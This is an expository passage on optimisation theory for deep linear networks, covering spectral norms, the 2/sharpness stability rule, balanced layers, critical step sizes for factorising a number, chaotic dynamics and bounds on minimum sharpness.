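# Spectral norms, step sizes and implicit regularisation in deep linear networks

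## Deep linear networks, matrix norms and the stability of gradient descent

A deep linear network is a neural network with no nonlinear functions between its layers. Each layer is a matrix of adjustable weights, and a network of depth L maps an input vector x to W_L…W_1 x. The product W = W_L…W_1, called the end-to-end matrix, is a single matrix, so extra layers do not let the network represent anything that one layer cannot. A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output restricts what the network can represent, because it limits the rank of W. The networks in this section have no such layer.

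Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly subtracting from each weight the derivative of the loss, a measure of the network's error, multiplied by a step size, or learning rate, η. In a deep linear network the loss is non-convex because it depends on a product of unknowns. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) proves this by setting all the weights to zero. The gradient is then zero too, because each layer's gradient contains the other layers as factors. A convex function has its global minimum wherever its gradient vanishes, so the loss can be convex only if the zero map minimises it.

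Deep linear networks are useful to theorists because they have many minima, saddle points and a strong dependence on the starting weights, as practical networks do, but their formulas are short enough to solve. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, trace the interest in them to Saxe and co-authors (2013), who saw learning behaviour in linear networks similar to that in simulations of nonlinear ones. Much of that behaviour depends on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. These norms limit the step size, affect how fast the loss falls and help determine which of many equivalent weight settings training can end in.

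### From regression to a target matrix

Suppose there are m training examples, with the inputs as columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs as columns of Y. Linear regression looks for the W that minimises (1/2m)‖WX − Y‖_F², where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying out the square gives

½ tr(W C Wᵀ) − tr(W Φᵀ) + constant, with C = XXᵀ/m and Φ = YXᵀ/m.

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and C is the empirical covariance of the inputs (without subtracting their mean). Whitened data are inputs transformed so that C is the identity matrix. For such data the first term is ½‖W‖_F², and completing the square leaves ½‖W − Φ‖_F² plus a constant that W does not affect. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, use this reduction to turn regression into the task of matching a target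 matrix Φ. With L layers the loss becomes the half-squared loss

½‖W_L…W_1 − Φ‖_F².

Whitening is a real restriction, since otherwise the covariance of the data also contributes to the curvature. The factor ½ is a convention, but it matters when comparing papers, because omitting it doubles every curvature and halves every limit on the step size.

### Singular values and the norms built from them

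A 2×2 matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. For a matrix A of any shape, they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA (or of AAᵀ, which has the same non-zero ones). For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which has the same length.

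| Norm | Definition | Value for this matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, ‖A‖ | largest singular value | 3 |
| Frobenius, ‖A‖_F | root of the sum of squared singular values, or of squared entries | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Nuclear | sum of the singular values | 4 |
| Schatten quasi-norm, p = ½ | p-th root of the sum of p-th powers, for p below 1 | (√3 + 1)² ≈ 7.46 |

The Schatten quasi-norm is called a quasi-norm because it violates the triangle inequality. Minimising these measures at a fixed Frobenius norm gives different matrices. Among 2×2 matrices with Frobenius norm √10, the spectral norm is smallest, about 2.24, when the two singular values are equal. The nuclear norm and the Schatten quasi-norm are smallest when the matrix has rank one, meaning one singular value is zero. The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their spectral norms.

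### Many weight settings for one map

Let Φ be the example matrix and let the network have two 2×2 layers. One exact solution is W_2 = I, W_1 = Φ. Another is W_2 = 10I, W_1 = Φ/10, where the layers have spectral norms 10 and 0.3. In general, multiplying one layer by a nonzero number a and dividing another by a leaves the network's function unchanged. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, point out that solutions with the same small loss can therefore have arbitrarily large weights.

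Rescaling by scalars gives only some of the solutions. Any invertible W_1 works if W_2 = ΦW_1⁻¹, so the solutions form a four-dimensional surface in the eight-dimensional space of weights. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) shows that the global minima of deeper and wider linear networks also form a smooth surface, given a full-rank input covariance and a target with distinct, positive singular values. It also recounts two older results on the squared loss. Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum is global with one hidden layer, and Kawaguchi later extended this to any depth. These networks therefore have no poor local minima, but the shape of the loss varies from one solution to another.

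In the example, adding a small matrix D to W_1 at the solution W_2 = aI, W_1 = Φ/a changes the product by aD and raises the loss from zero to ½a²‖D‖_F². The curvature, meaning the second derivative along a direction of unit length, is therefore a², which is 100 when a = 10. A small a also gives high curvature, because W_1 becomes large. At a = 0.1, W_1 has spectral norm 30, and changing W_2 in the worst direction gives a curvature of 900.

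### The 2/sharpness rule

Curvature limits the step size η. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, derive the limit from a quadratic in one variable, ½λx² with λ > 0. The gradient is λx, so one update takes x to x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x, and after t updates x is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. This shrinks to zero if 1 − ηλ is strictly between −1 and 1, which for positive η means η < 2/λ. If η is larger than 2/λ, each update moves x to the other side of the minimum and farther away from it.

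A quadratic in many variables splits into separate one-variable problems along the eigenvectors of its Hessian, and the steepest one limits the step size η. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues 20 and 1, for which the threshold is 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8, so it shrinks towards zero. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the steep coordinate diverges, even though the shallow one converges. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) describes gradient descent on quadratics as either converging or blowing up exponentially. The one exception is at exactly η = 0.1, where the steep coordinate flips sign indefinitely. Stability therefore requires η to be at most 2/sharpness, and convergence requires it to be strictly less.

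Most losses are approximately quadratic near a minimum. The gradient there equals the Hessian H times the displacement from the minimum, up to an error that shrinks faster than the displacement. One update therefore multiplies a small displacement by approximately I − ηH. If this matrix has an eigenvalue below −1, the weights move away from the minimum. *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* (Nar and Sastry, 2018) gives a one-variable example in which the step size determines the solution. The loss (x² + 1)(x − 1)²(x − 2)² is zero at its two minima, x = 1 and x = 2. The curvatures there are 4 and 10, so the step-size limits are 0.5 and 0.2. If gradient descent with η = 0.3 converges from a random start, it almost surely converges to x = 1.

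The minima of deep linear networks form a surface along which the Hessian has eigenvalue zero, so the update leaves displacements in these flat directions unchanged. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, show that the 2/η threshold still applies to directions that leave the surface. If a minimum's sharpness is below 2/η, a set of starting points with positive volume converges to it or to nearby minima on the surface. This does not happen locally when the sharpness is above 2/η. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives the same threshold for linear networks with several parallel paths. In the rescaling example, gradient descent cannot reach the solution with a = 10 when the step size is above 0.02. For a loss that depends on the product of two numbers, *Product-Stability*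 (2026) describes iterates moving away from a minimum that is too sharp, even when they start arbitrarily close to it.

The rule is local and predicts less away from a minimum. Cohen and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images at η = 0.01. The sharpness climbed to 2/η = 200, the weights began to oscillate, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss resumed falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered near 200, a regime they named the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) also notes that large-scale training often crosses the boundary without instability. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a point where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, but a sharpness above that value does not by itself mean that training will fail.

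### How fast the loss falls

Guarantees on speed usually need two constants. One is a smoothness constant K, an upper bound on the spectral norm of the Hessian over a region. If the region contains the whole segment between the old and new weights, one step lowers the loss by at least (η − Kη²/2) times the squared length of the gradient, and this factor is positive for η < 2/K. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises textbook theory as guaranteeing a falling loss whenever η is below 2/sharpness. Where the curvature varies, the guarantee needs a bound that holds along the entire step, which K provides.

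Even if the loss falls at every step, it could fall more and more slowly. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition rules this out by keeping the gradient large while the loss is large. It requires half the gradient's squared length to be at least μ times the excess of the loss over its minimum, for some constant μ > 0. Xu and colleagues combine the two inequalities to show that each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − 2μη + μKη². This bound is smallest at η = 1/K, where it equals 1 − μ/K, so the loss converges exponentially fast to its minimum.

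For a single matrix W fitted directly to Φ, the Hessian is the identity, so K = μ = 1. The step size limit is 2, and one step with η = 1 reaches Φ exactly. Xu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a two-layer linear network has no finite K and no positive μ valid for all weights. As in the examples above, no finite K exists because rescaling the layers can make the curvature a² arbitrarily large, and no positive μ exists because at zero weights the gradient is zero but the loss is not. Any guarantee for deep linear networks must therefore show that training stays in a region where the layers are neither too large nor too close to zero.

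### Gradient flow and balanced layers

One tool for showing this is a quantity that training barely changes. It is exactly constant under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero, in which the weights follow a smooth curve with velocity equal to minus the gradient. Write G for the derivative of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix; for the half-squared loss, G = W − Φ. The chain rule gives the velocity of layer i as

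dW_i/dt = −(W_L…W_{i+1})ᵀ G (W_{i−1}…W_1)ᵀ,

where an empty product stands for the identity. Multiply the velocity of layer i+1 on the left by W_{i+1}ᵀ, and the velocity of layer i on the right by W_iᵀ. Both results equal −(W_L…W_{i+1})ᵀ G (W_i…W_1)ᵀ, so

W_{i+1}ᵀ (dW_{i+1}/dt) = (dW_i/dt) W_iᵀ.

If we add its transpose to each side, the left side becomes the time derivative of W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} and the right side becomes the time derivative of W_iW_iᵀ. The difference W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ is therefore constant. Cohen and Razin give this proof for any smooth loss of the end-to-end matrix, and it does not depend on the target. Taking traces shows that the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers is also constant.

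Layers are balanced when the conserved difference is zero, so that W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} = W_iW_iᵀ for every i. Layer i has a singular value decomposition W_i = U_iS_iV_iᵀ, where U_i and V_i are orthogonal (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and S_i is diagonal, with the singular values as its entries. The columns of U_i are eigenvectors of W_iW_iᵀ, and the columns of V_{i+1} are eigenvectors of W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1}. Balance makes these two matrices equal, so for square layers we can choose decompositions in which V_{i+1} = U_i and every layer has the same S. Each V_{i+1}ᵀ then cancels the U_i next to it, and the product of the L layers is U_L S^L V_1ᵀ. The layers therefore all have the same singular values, and the singular values of the product are their L-th powers. Rectangular layers share their non-zero singular values in the same way.

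For the example matrix, two balanced layers each have singular values √3 ≈ 1.73 and 1, and with ten layers the larger one is about 1.12. No other factorisation with the same number of layers has a smaller maximum spectral norm. The layers' spectral norms must multiply to at least ‖Φ‖, so at least one of them is ‖Φ‖^(1/L) or more, and balanced layers all have exactly that value.

*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) describes balance as a widely adopted assumption in this literature. Assuming balance does not reduce expressive power, because every linear map has a balanced factorisation, and training from small weights nearly satisfies the assumption. If the initial entries are of size ε, the conserved difference is of order ε², and it stays that small while the layers grow. Gradient flow from such small weights cannot reach the solution W_2 =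 10I, W_1 = Φ/10, whose difference is close to 100I.

With finite steps, the conservation law holds only approximately. In one update of gradient descent, the terms proportional to η cancel as before, but terms proportional to η² remain. Du and colleagues use this to analyse low-rank matrix factorisation. They shrink the step size slightly faster than 1/√t, so that the squares of the steps have a finite sum, and prove that the two factors stay nearly balanced and converge to a bounded global minimum. They also extend part of the law to nonlinear networks. With ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, gradient flow still conserves the difference between the squared lengths of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. The full matrix identity requires two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them.

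### Implicit regularisation

Ordinary regularisation adds a term to the loss to favour some solutions over others. Earlier work made two-layer factorisation tractable by adding ⅛‖W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ‖_F², which penalises imbalance between the layers. Du and colleagues ran gradient descent from random weights with and without this penalty. Without it, gradient descent also reached a global minimum at a competitive speed, and the ratio of the two layers' norms stayed constant throughout. Implicit regularisation is a preference of this kind that comes from the algorithm and its starting point rather than from a term in the loss. Chemnitz and colleagues use the related name "implicit bias" more narrowly, for a tendency towards solutions that also predict well on new data, which the definition used here does not require.

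When the data determine Φ completely, every global minimum computes the same map, and the preference affects only how that map is factored across the layers. When the data leave part of the map undetermined, the preference also affects the predictions. Suppose the lower right entry of the example matrix is missing, leaving the rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). Any number fits the three known entries. Setting the missing entry to 4 minimises the rank, 1 minimises the nuclear norm, 0 the Frobenius norm and −1 the spectral norm. A deep linear network trained on the three known entries will also fill in a number, but the loss does not determine which one.

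## Factoring one number into two: the exact critical step size

The simplest deep linear network has one input, one output and one hidden layer of d units. Its first layer is a column v of d weights and its second layer is a row uᵀ. The end-to-end matrix is the single number uᵀv, the target is a number y, and the half-squared loss is ½(uᵀv − y)². When d = 1, training means writing y as a product of two numbers. The spectral norm of each layer is the length of its weight vector, ‖u‖ or ‖v‖. The largest step size at which gradient descent converges on this network has an exact formula.

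### Sharpness equals squared norm

Write r = uᵀv − y for the error. The gradient is rv with respect to u and ru with respect to v. Differentiating again gives a Hessian with vvᵀ and uuᵀ as its diagonal blocks, and vuᵀ + rI and its transpose as the other two. At a minimum r is zero, and the four blocks together form ggᵀ, where g is the vector made by stacking v on top of u. This matrix multiplies g by ‖g‖² and sends every vector perpendicular to g to zero. The Hessian therefore has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and the sharpness of a minimum is

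‖u‖² + ‖v‖².

This sum is at least 2‖u‖‖v‖, which is at least 2|uᵀv| = 2|y|. Both inequalities are equalities only if u = v (or u = −v for negative y), which is the balance condition for this network. The flattest minima therefore have sharpness 2|y|, and they are also the balanced minima and the ones with the smallest norm. When d is 2 or more, equal lengths alone do not make a minimum flat. The vectors u = (√10, 3) and v = (√10, −3) have equal lengths and product 1, but the sharpness there is 38.

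When y = 1 and d = 1, the minima form the hyperbola uv = 1. The flattest are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with sharpness 2. At (2, ½) the sharpness is 4 + ¼ = 4.25, so by the 2/sharpness rule this minimum is stable only for η up to 2/4.25, or about 0.47.

### The critical step size and its two terms

The 2/sharpness rule determines whether a run can stay at (2, ½). It does not determine whether a run that leaves will reach some other minimum. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, settle that question for almost every start, meaning all starts except a set of zero volume. Let S be the value of ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² at the start, and r the error there. Gradient descent converges to a global minimum if η is below

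η* = min{ 1/|y| , 8 / (S + √(S² − 16yr)) }

and does not converge to any minimum if η is above it.

The first term is the stability limit of the flattest minima, 2/(2|y|) = 1/|y|. If η exceeds this limit, every minimum has sharpness above 2/η and therefore repels nearby runs. As a result, runs can converge to a minimum only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

The second term depends on the start. One update replaces u by u − ηrv and v by v − ηru. Working out the new error and the new squared norm shows that they depend only on the old error and the old squared norm, however many hidden units there are. In the scaled variables z = ηr and w = ηS, the update is

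new z = z³ + ηyz² − zw + z,
new w = (1 + z²)w − 4z(z + ηy).

If w = 4 + ηyz, the first line becomes new z = z³ − 3z and the second becomes new w = 4 + ηy(new z), so a run that starts on this line in the (z, w) plane stays on it. In weight space, the line corresponds to an ellipse centred on zero (an ellipsoid if d > 1). Liang and Montúfar prove that, for η below 1/|y|, almost every start inside the ellipse converges to a minimum and almost every start outside it diverges. The ellipse shrinks as the step size grows, and the second term is the step size at which it passes through the starting point.

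Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, explains why runs inside the ellipse converge. For y = 1, the ellipses for step sizes δ between 0 and 2 are nested, and each point lies on exactly one of them, apart from a short segment of balanced points at the centre. The δ of that ellipse equals the second term of the critical step size at that point. Moon shows that if η is below δ, the next update lands strictly inside the current ellipse unless the gradient is already zero. The second term therefore rises at every step, so if η starts below it, η stays below it. Since δ cannot exceed 2, the increases must shrink to zero. For η below 1, Moon proves that almost every such run converges to a minimum.

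At a minimum, r is zero and the second term is 4/S, twice the stability limit. At (2, ½), this term is 4/4.25, or about 0.94. Almost every run that starts very close to (2, ½) therefore behaves as follows.

| Step size η | Outcome | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.47 | converges to a minimum close to (2, ½) | about 4.25 |
| 0.47 to 0.94 | leaves (2, ½) and converges to another minimum | between 2 and 2/η |
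| 0.94 to 1 | diverges | none |
| above 1 | does not converge to any minimum | none |

At η = 0.6, for example, a run can settle only where u² + v² is at most 2/0.6, or about 3.33, so the larger weight there is at most √3 ≈ 1.73. Starting from (2, 0.51), the error changes sign at every update and at first grows by a factor of about 1.55 each time. The loss rises from 0.0002 to about 0.31 at the ninth step. The oscillations then shrink, and the run converges to about (1.42, 0.70), where the sharpness is about 2.5.

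Some runs with η above 1/|y| do not diverge. For η|y| between 1 and √5 − 1 (about 1.24), Moon proves that gradient descent from almost every starting point inside the corresponding ellipse ends up alternating between two balanced points. With y = 1 and η = 1.1, the two weights become equal and alternate between about 1.12 and 0.81, or between the negatives of these values. Their product alternates between about 1.25 and 0.66 instead of converging to 1.

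### How large steps balance the factors

The run from (2, 0.51) ended with its two weights closer together than they began. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, had earlier proved that large steps have this effect. For positive y, their theorem covers almost every start and step sizes up to

min{ 4/(S + 4y) , 1/(3y) }.

Within this range, gradient descent converges to a global minimum at which ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² is at most 2/η. Since uᵀv = y at this minimum, the squared distance ‖u − v‖² is at most 2/η − 2y, a bound that shrinks as η grows.

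The theorem is most informative for very unbalanced starts. Near (2, ½) it applies only to step sizes up to ⅓, which is below the 0.47 at which that minimum becomes unstable, so it does not cover the run above. Near (10, 0.1) the sharpness is about 100, the minimum becomes unstable at a step size of 0.02, and the critical step size is 0.04. The theorem applies up to about 0.0385, where it guarantees a final sharpness of at most 52. That is about half the initial sharpness, but still 26 times that of the flattest minimum.

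The cause of the balancing is visible in the update itself. Adding and subtracting the formulas for the new u and v shows that each step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηr and u − v by 1 + ηr. The difference ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² is the inner product of these two vectors, so each step multiplies it by

1 − η²r².

When the steps are small, η²r² is tiny and the difference between the layers hardly changes. When a minimum is too sharp for the step size, the error grows until η²r² is no longer tiny, and the difference then shrinks. In the run from (2, 0.51), the difference fell from 3.74 to about 1.53, mostly during the six steps with the largest errors.

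Wang and colleagues divide such a run into two phases. In the first, ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² tends to fall, at every step or at every other step, while the run moves away from sharp minima. In the second, the run converges to a flatter minimum. They tested step sizes below and above the stability limit, starting from vectors with lengths 9 and 1, 19 and 1, and 99 and 1. Below the limit, the lengths hardly changed and the loss fell steadily. Above it, the loss was erratic at first, and larger steps left a smaller gap between the lengths.

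Their most striking example started with ten-dimensional vectors of lengths 18 and 0.09, with y = 1 and η ≈ 0.0122. The distance ‖u − v‖ fell from about 18 to 0.015, although the theorem guarantees only a final distance below about 12.7. This step size was about 99 per cent of Liang and Montúfar's critical value. Near that value the outcome is very sensitive to the starting point, so the run is weak evidence about how balanced other runs would be.

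### Chaotic dependence on the start

On the boundary ellipse, the scaled error z always lies between −2 and 2, and each update changes it to z³ − 3z. If z = 2cos θ, the new value is 2cos 3θ, so each update triples the angle θ and any error in it. After 20 steps, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ radians grows to about a third of a radian. Near the ellipse, ηr can be close to 2 or −2, which makes the factor 1 − η²r² close to −3. One step can then almost triple the difference between ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² and reverse its sign.

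A standard measure of such complexity is topological entropy, the exponential rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. A positive value is a common criterion for chaos. Liang and Montúfar prove that when η|y| < 1, gradient descent on this loss has entropy at least log 3, so the number of distinguishable N-step trajectories grows at least roughly as fast as 3ᴺ. They also find periodic orbits of every length. For one hidden unit, they show that no nonconstant continuous function of the two weights is conserved along every run, so the conservation law of gradient flow has no exact counterpart at a fixed positive step size.

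The ellipse itself has zero volume, so a random start almost never lies on it. But a start close to the ellipse follows the chaotic motion for a while before moving inwards or diverging, and the minimum it eventually reaches depends on where it leaves. Liang and Montúfar prove that every neighbourhood of every boundary point, however small, contains starts that lead to

- a minimum of any chosen norm, from the smallest possible upwards,
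- a minimum at which the layers are more unbalanced than any chosen amount,
- the saddle at zero, where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not minimal (if y is not zero).

This is consistent with the proof by Wang and colleagues that the final squared norm cannot exceed 2/η, because their bound excludes a set of starting points with zero volume. The starting points that lead to the saddle, or to a minimum with squared norm above 2/η, all belong to such a set. They exist arbitrarily close to every boundary point, but a randomly chosen starting point has probability zero of being one of them.

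Below the bound, the final norm remains unpredictable near the boundary. Liang and Montúfar prove that, for any interval of squared norms between 2|y| and 2/η, every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains a set of starts with positive volume that ends in that interval. In one experiment with 640,000 evenly spaced starts from a small square crossed by the boundary, the final norms, the imbalance between the factors and the number of steps to converge all varied widely. Large steps therefore rule out sharp minima, but near the critical step size they do not favour the flattest remaining ones.

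How much the chaos affects the final sharpness depends on how unbalanced the start is. Near a minimum of sharpness S greater than 4|y|, the critical step size is η = 4/S, where 2/η = S/2. A run just below this step size almost certainly ends with a sharpness of roughly S/2 or less, and it can end anywhere from there down to 2|y|. A run that starts near (10, 0.1) can therefore end with a sharpness anywhere between 2 and about 50. For a run that starts near (2, ½), the range is only 2 to about 2.13.

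Liang and Montúfar saw a similar pattern in a nonlinear network. They trained a depth-three ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10, starting each run from the same random weights and varying the step size. Over a range of moderate step sizes, the final sharpness was close to 2/η, as in other work on the edge of stability. At larger step sizes, it changed erratically from one step size to the next and took almost every value below 2/η.

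### An L2 penalty makes the boundary fractal

Adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), is a standard way to rule out minima with very large weights. Its counterpart in deep network training is weight decay. If λ is positive and smaller than |y|, the only global minima are balanced, with ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² = |y| − λ. For one hidden unit, y = 1 and λ = 0.1, these minima are approximately (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95).

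The penalty gives all the global minima the same norm, but it makes it harder to predict whether a run converges. Without the penalty, the boundary between convergence and divergence is a smooth ellipse, but Liang and Montúfar prove that a small penalty makes it a fractal. In the two coordinates uᵀv and ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², the boundary consists of three distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three more, and so on. For y = 0 they also prove that the region of convergence has spikes that extend to infinity, and observe the same shape for other targets.

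Their numerical estimate of the boundary's box-counting dimension is 1.249. This dimension measures how quickly the number of small boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink, and it is 1 for a smooth curve. The higher the dimension, the less it helps to know the starting point more precisely. If the boundary were smooth, ten times the precision would reduce the share of wrong predictions by a factor of about 10. With a dimension of 1.249, the usual scaling law gives a factor of only about 5.6.

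A convergent run can also reach either of two global minima, the one closest to its start or the one farthest from it. Infinitely many boundary points have, arbitrarily close to them, both starts that lead to the closest minimum and starts that lead to the farthest. If the penalty is small enough for the theorem to apply, almost every run converges when η is below 8/(4λ + Q), where Q = S + √(S² − 16yr) is the denominator of the second term in the critical step size. Almost every run reaches the closest minimum when η is below half that value. With y = 1 and λ = 0.1, almost every run that starts near (2, ½) converges when η is below about 0.90, and converges to (0.95, 0.95) when η is below about 0.45.

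### From numbers to matrices

For two layers and a matrix target Φ, Liang and Montúfar rotate the weights so that Φ becomes diagonal, with its singular values y_1, y_2, … as entries. Each singular value then has its own pair of weight vectors, u_i and v_i. If the hidden layer is wide enough and both vectors of each pair start perpendicular to both vectors of every other pair, every update keeps them perpendicular, and each pair evolves exactly as in the scalar problem with target y_i. The critical step size for the whole network is the smallest one among the pairs. It is at most 1/‖Φ‖, the smallest of the terms 1/|y_i|, because the spectral norm ‖Φ‖ is the largest singular value. For the example matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose singular values are 3 and 1, this upper limit is ⅓.

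The chaos and the fractal boundary carry over to these starts, which include some common choices, such as multiples of the identity when Φ is diagonal. But if Φ has more than one column, these starts have zero volume in the space of all starts, so a random start is almost never one of them. Liang and Montúfar also observed chaotic behaviour from general starts and in factorisations with more than two layers, but they leave the theory of both cases open.

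Other results cover more general starts but are less exact. When Φ has rank one and the hidden layer has one unit, Moon proves convergence for almost every start in an explicit region. That region is not the largest possible, since some runs from outside it enter it after one step. Wang and colleagues prove convergence and the 2/η bound for the best rank-one approximation to a multiple of the identity matrix, with slightly smaller step sizes than in the scalar case. For general square matrices, they have to assume convergence, and then show that, for almost every start, the squared Frobenius norms of the two layers sum to less than 2/(cη), where c is a positive constant that depends on the dimensions. In experiments with a random 6×6 target and 100 hidden units, larger steps again produced more balanced layers.

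One difficulty with matrices is that the flattest minima can form a continuous set. With one hidden unit and a non-zero scalar target y, there are only two flattest minima. With more hidden units, they form a sphere, because any u of squared length |y| gives a flattest minimum. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) extends a theory of large steps near a single isolated flattest minimum to continuous families of them, and shows that matrix factorisation requires this extension. It also allows outputs with several components, whereas the earlier theory handled only scalar outputs.

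## The largest stable step size in a deep linear network

When two factors multiply to a single number, the critical step size is known exactly for almost every initialisation. Deeper networks with matrix layers have no such formula, but two weaker results hold at every depth. If the spectral norms of all the layers stay below some bound, that bound gives a step size at which every update lowers the loss. The spectral norm of the target gives an upper limit on the step size, above which a random initialisation almost never leads to a minimum.

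### A safe step size for bounded layers

To find a smoothness constant K, take the region where every layer has spectral norm at most B. Move each layer W_i by tU_i, where the squared Frobenius norms of the directions U_i sum to 1, and differentiate the loss twice with respect to t. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, do this for the loss without the factor ½. Halving their result gives

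‖Σ_i P_i U_i Q_i‖_F² + 2 Σ_{k<i} ⟨W − Φ, P_i U_i M_ik U_k Q_k⟩.

Here P_i is the product of the layers after layer i, Q_i the product of the layers before it, and M_ik the product of the layers between layers k and i. Angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices.

In the first term, each P_i U_i Q_i contains L − 1 layers, so its Frobenius norm is at most B^(L−1)‖U_i‖_F. The squares of the L numbers ‖U_i‖_F sum to 1, so the numbers themselves sum to at most √L. The first term is therefore at most L·B^(2L−2). In the second term, each bracket contains L − 2 layers and is at most B^(L−2)‖W − Φ‖ ‖U_i‖_F‖U_k‖_F. Twice the sum of ‖U_i‖_F‖U_k‖_F over all pairs equals the square of the sum minus the sum of the squares, which is at most L − 1. Adding the two bounds gives

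K = L·B^(2L−2) + (L−1)·B^(L−2)·‖W − Φ‖.

The second part disappears as W approaches Φ. Replacing ‖W − Φ‖ with its largest possible value, B^L + ‖Φ‖, gives a constant K that holds over the whole region. Norm bounds alone cannot give a smaller K, because when Φ = 0 and every layer is B times the identity, the Hessian's spectral norm equals K, which is then (2L−1)·B^(2L−2).

For four layers and an error ‖W − Φ‖ of at most 1, the formula gives the following values.

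| | B = 1.2 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First part, 4B⁶ | 11.9 | 256 |
| Second part, 3B²‖W − Φ‖ | 4.3 | 12 |
| K | 16.3 | 268 |
| Step-size limit 2/K | 0.12 | 0.0075 |

Raising the bound from 1.2 to 2 cuts the safe step size by a factor of about 16. If the weights before and after an update both lie in the region, the segment between them does too, because the region is convex. The update then lowers the loss if η is below 2/K and the error bound holds along the segment. The formula does not guarantee that training stays in the region, so a convergence proof has to establish that separately for each type of initialisation.

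A smaller B allows larger steps, but B must be at least ‖Φ‖^(1/L) for the network to fit Φ, because any exact solution has a layer with at least that spectral norm. With four layers, B = 1.2 is enough for targets with a spectral norm up to 2.07, and B = 2 is enough for targets with a norm up to 16. If B takes its lowest value and W = Φ, then K is L·‖Φ‖^(2−2/L), which is the smallest sharpness any global minimum can have.

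### The exact sharpness of a minimum

At a global minimum W − Φ is zero, so only the first term of the second derivative remains. It measures how far a change in the layers moves the end-to-end matrix. The Hessian therefore has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a smaller linear map, which acts on matrices Z of the same shape as Φ:

Z ↦ Σ_i P_i P_iᵀ Z Q_iᵀ Q_i.

Kamber and Parhi prove, in an equivalent form, that the sharpness of any global minimum is the largest eigenvalue of this map. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, had called a closed form for the sharpness of arbitrary minima intractable. With d inputs and d outputs, the map has at most d² non-zero eigenvalues, while the network has at least Ld² weights. At least a fraction 1 − 1/L of the Hessian's eigenvalues are therefore zero, and the corresponding directions are flat.

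With two layers the map is Z ↦ W_2W_2ᵀZ + ZW_1ᵀW_1. Let u be a left singular vector of W_2 and v a right singular vector of W_1. The map multiplies the matrix uvᵀ by the sum of the squares of the two corresponding singular values. The largest such sum is

‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖².

For one input and one output, this formula reduces to the sum of squared lengths found for two factors. For the 2×2 example matrix with spectral norm 3, the solution W_2 = 10I, W_1 = Φ/10 has sharpness 10² + 0.3² = 100.09. The sharpness depends only on the largest singular value of each layer, not on how the two layers' singular vectors align.

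In deeper networks, the sharpness also depends on the products P_i and Q_i, so the individual norms no longer determine it. The simplest case has a single weight w_i in each layer and a target y. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that a minimum in this case has sharpness y²(1/w_1² + … + 1/w_L²), so one small weight is enough to make it sharp. With y = 1 and weights 0.1, √10 and √10, the sharpness is 100.2, compared with 3 when all three weights are 1.

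### The ceiling on the step size

Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the flattest minima have sharpness

L·‖Φ‖^(2−2/L).

An earlier bound by Nar and Sastry leads to the same value. Let u and v be the left and right singular vectors of Φ for its largest singular value. Write p_i for the length of W_i…W_1v, which is what the first i layers make of v, and q_i for the length of uᵀW_L…W_i. Nar and Sastry prove that gradient descent from a random start can converge to a given solution only if

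η ≤ 2 / Σ_i p_{i−1}² q_{i+1}².

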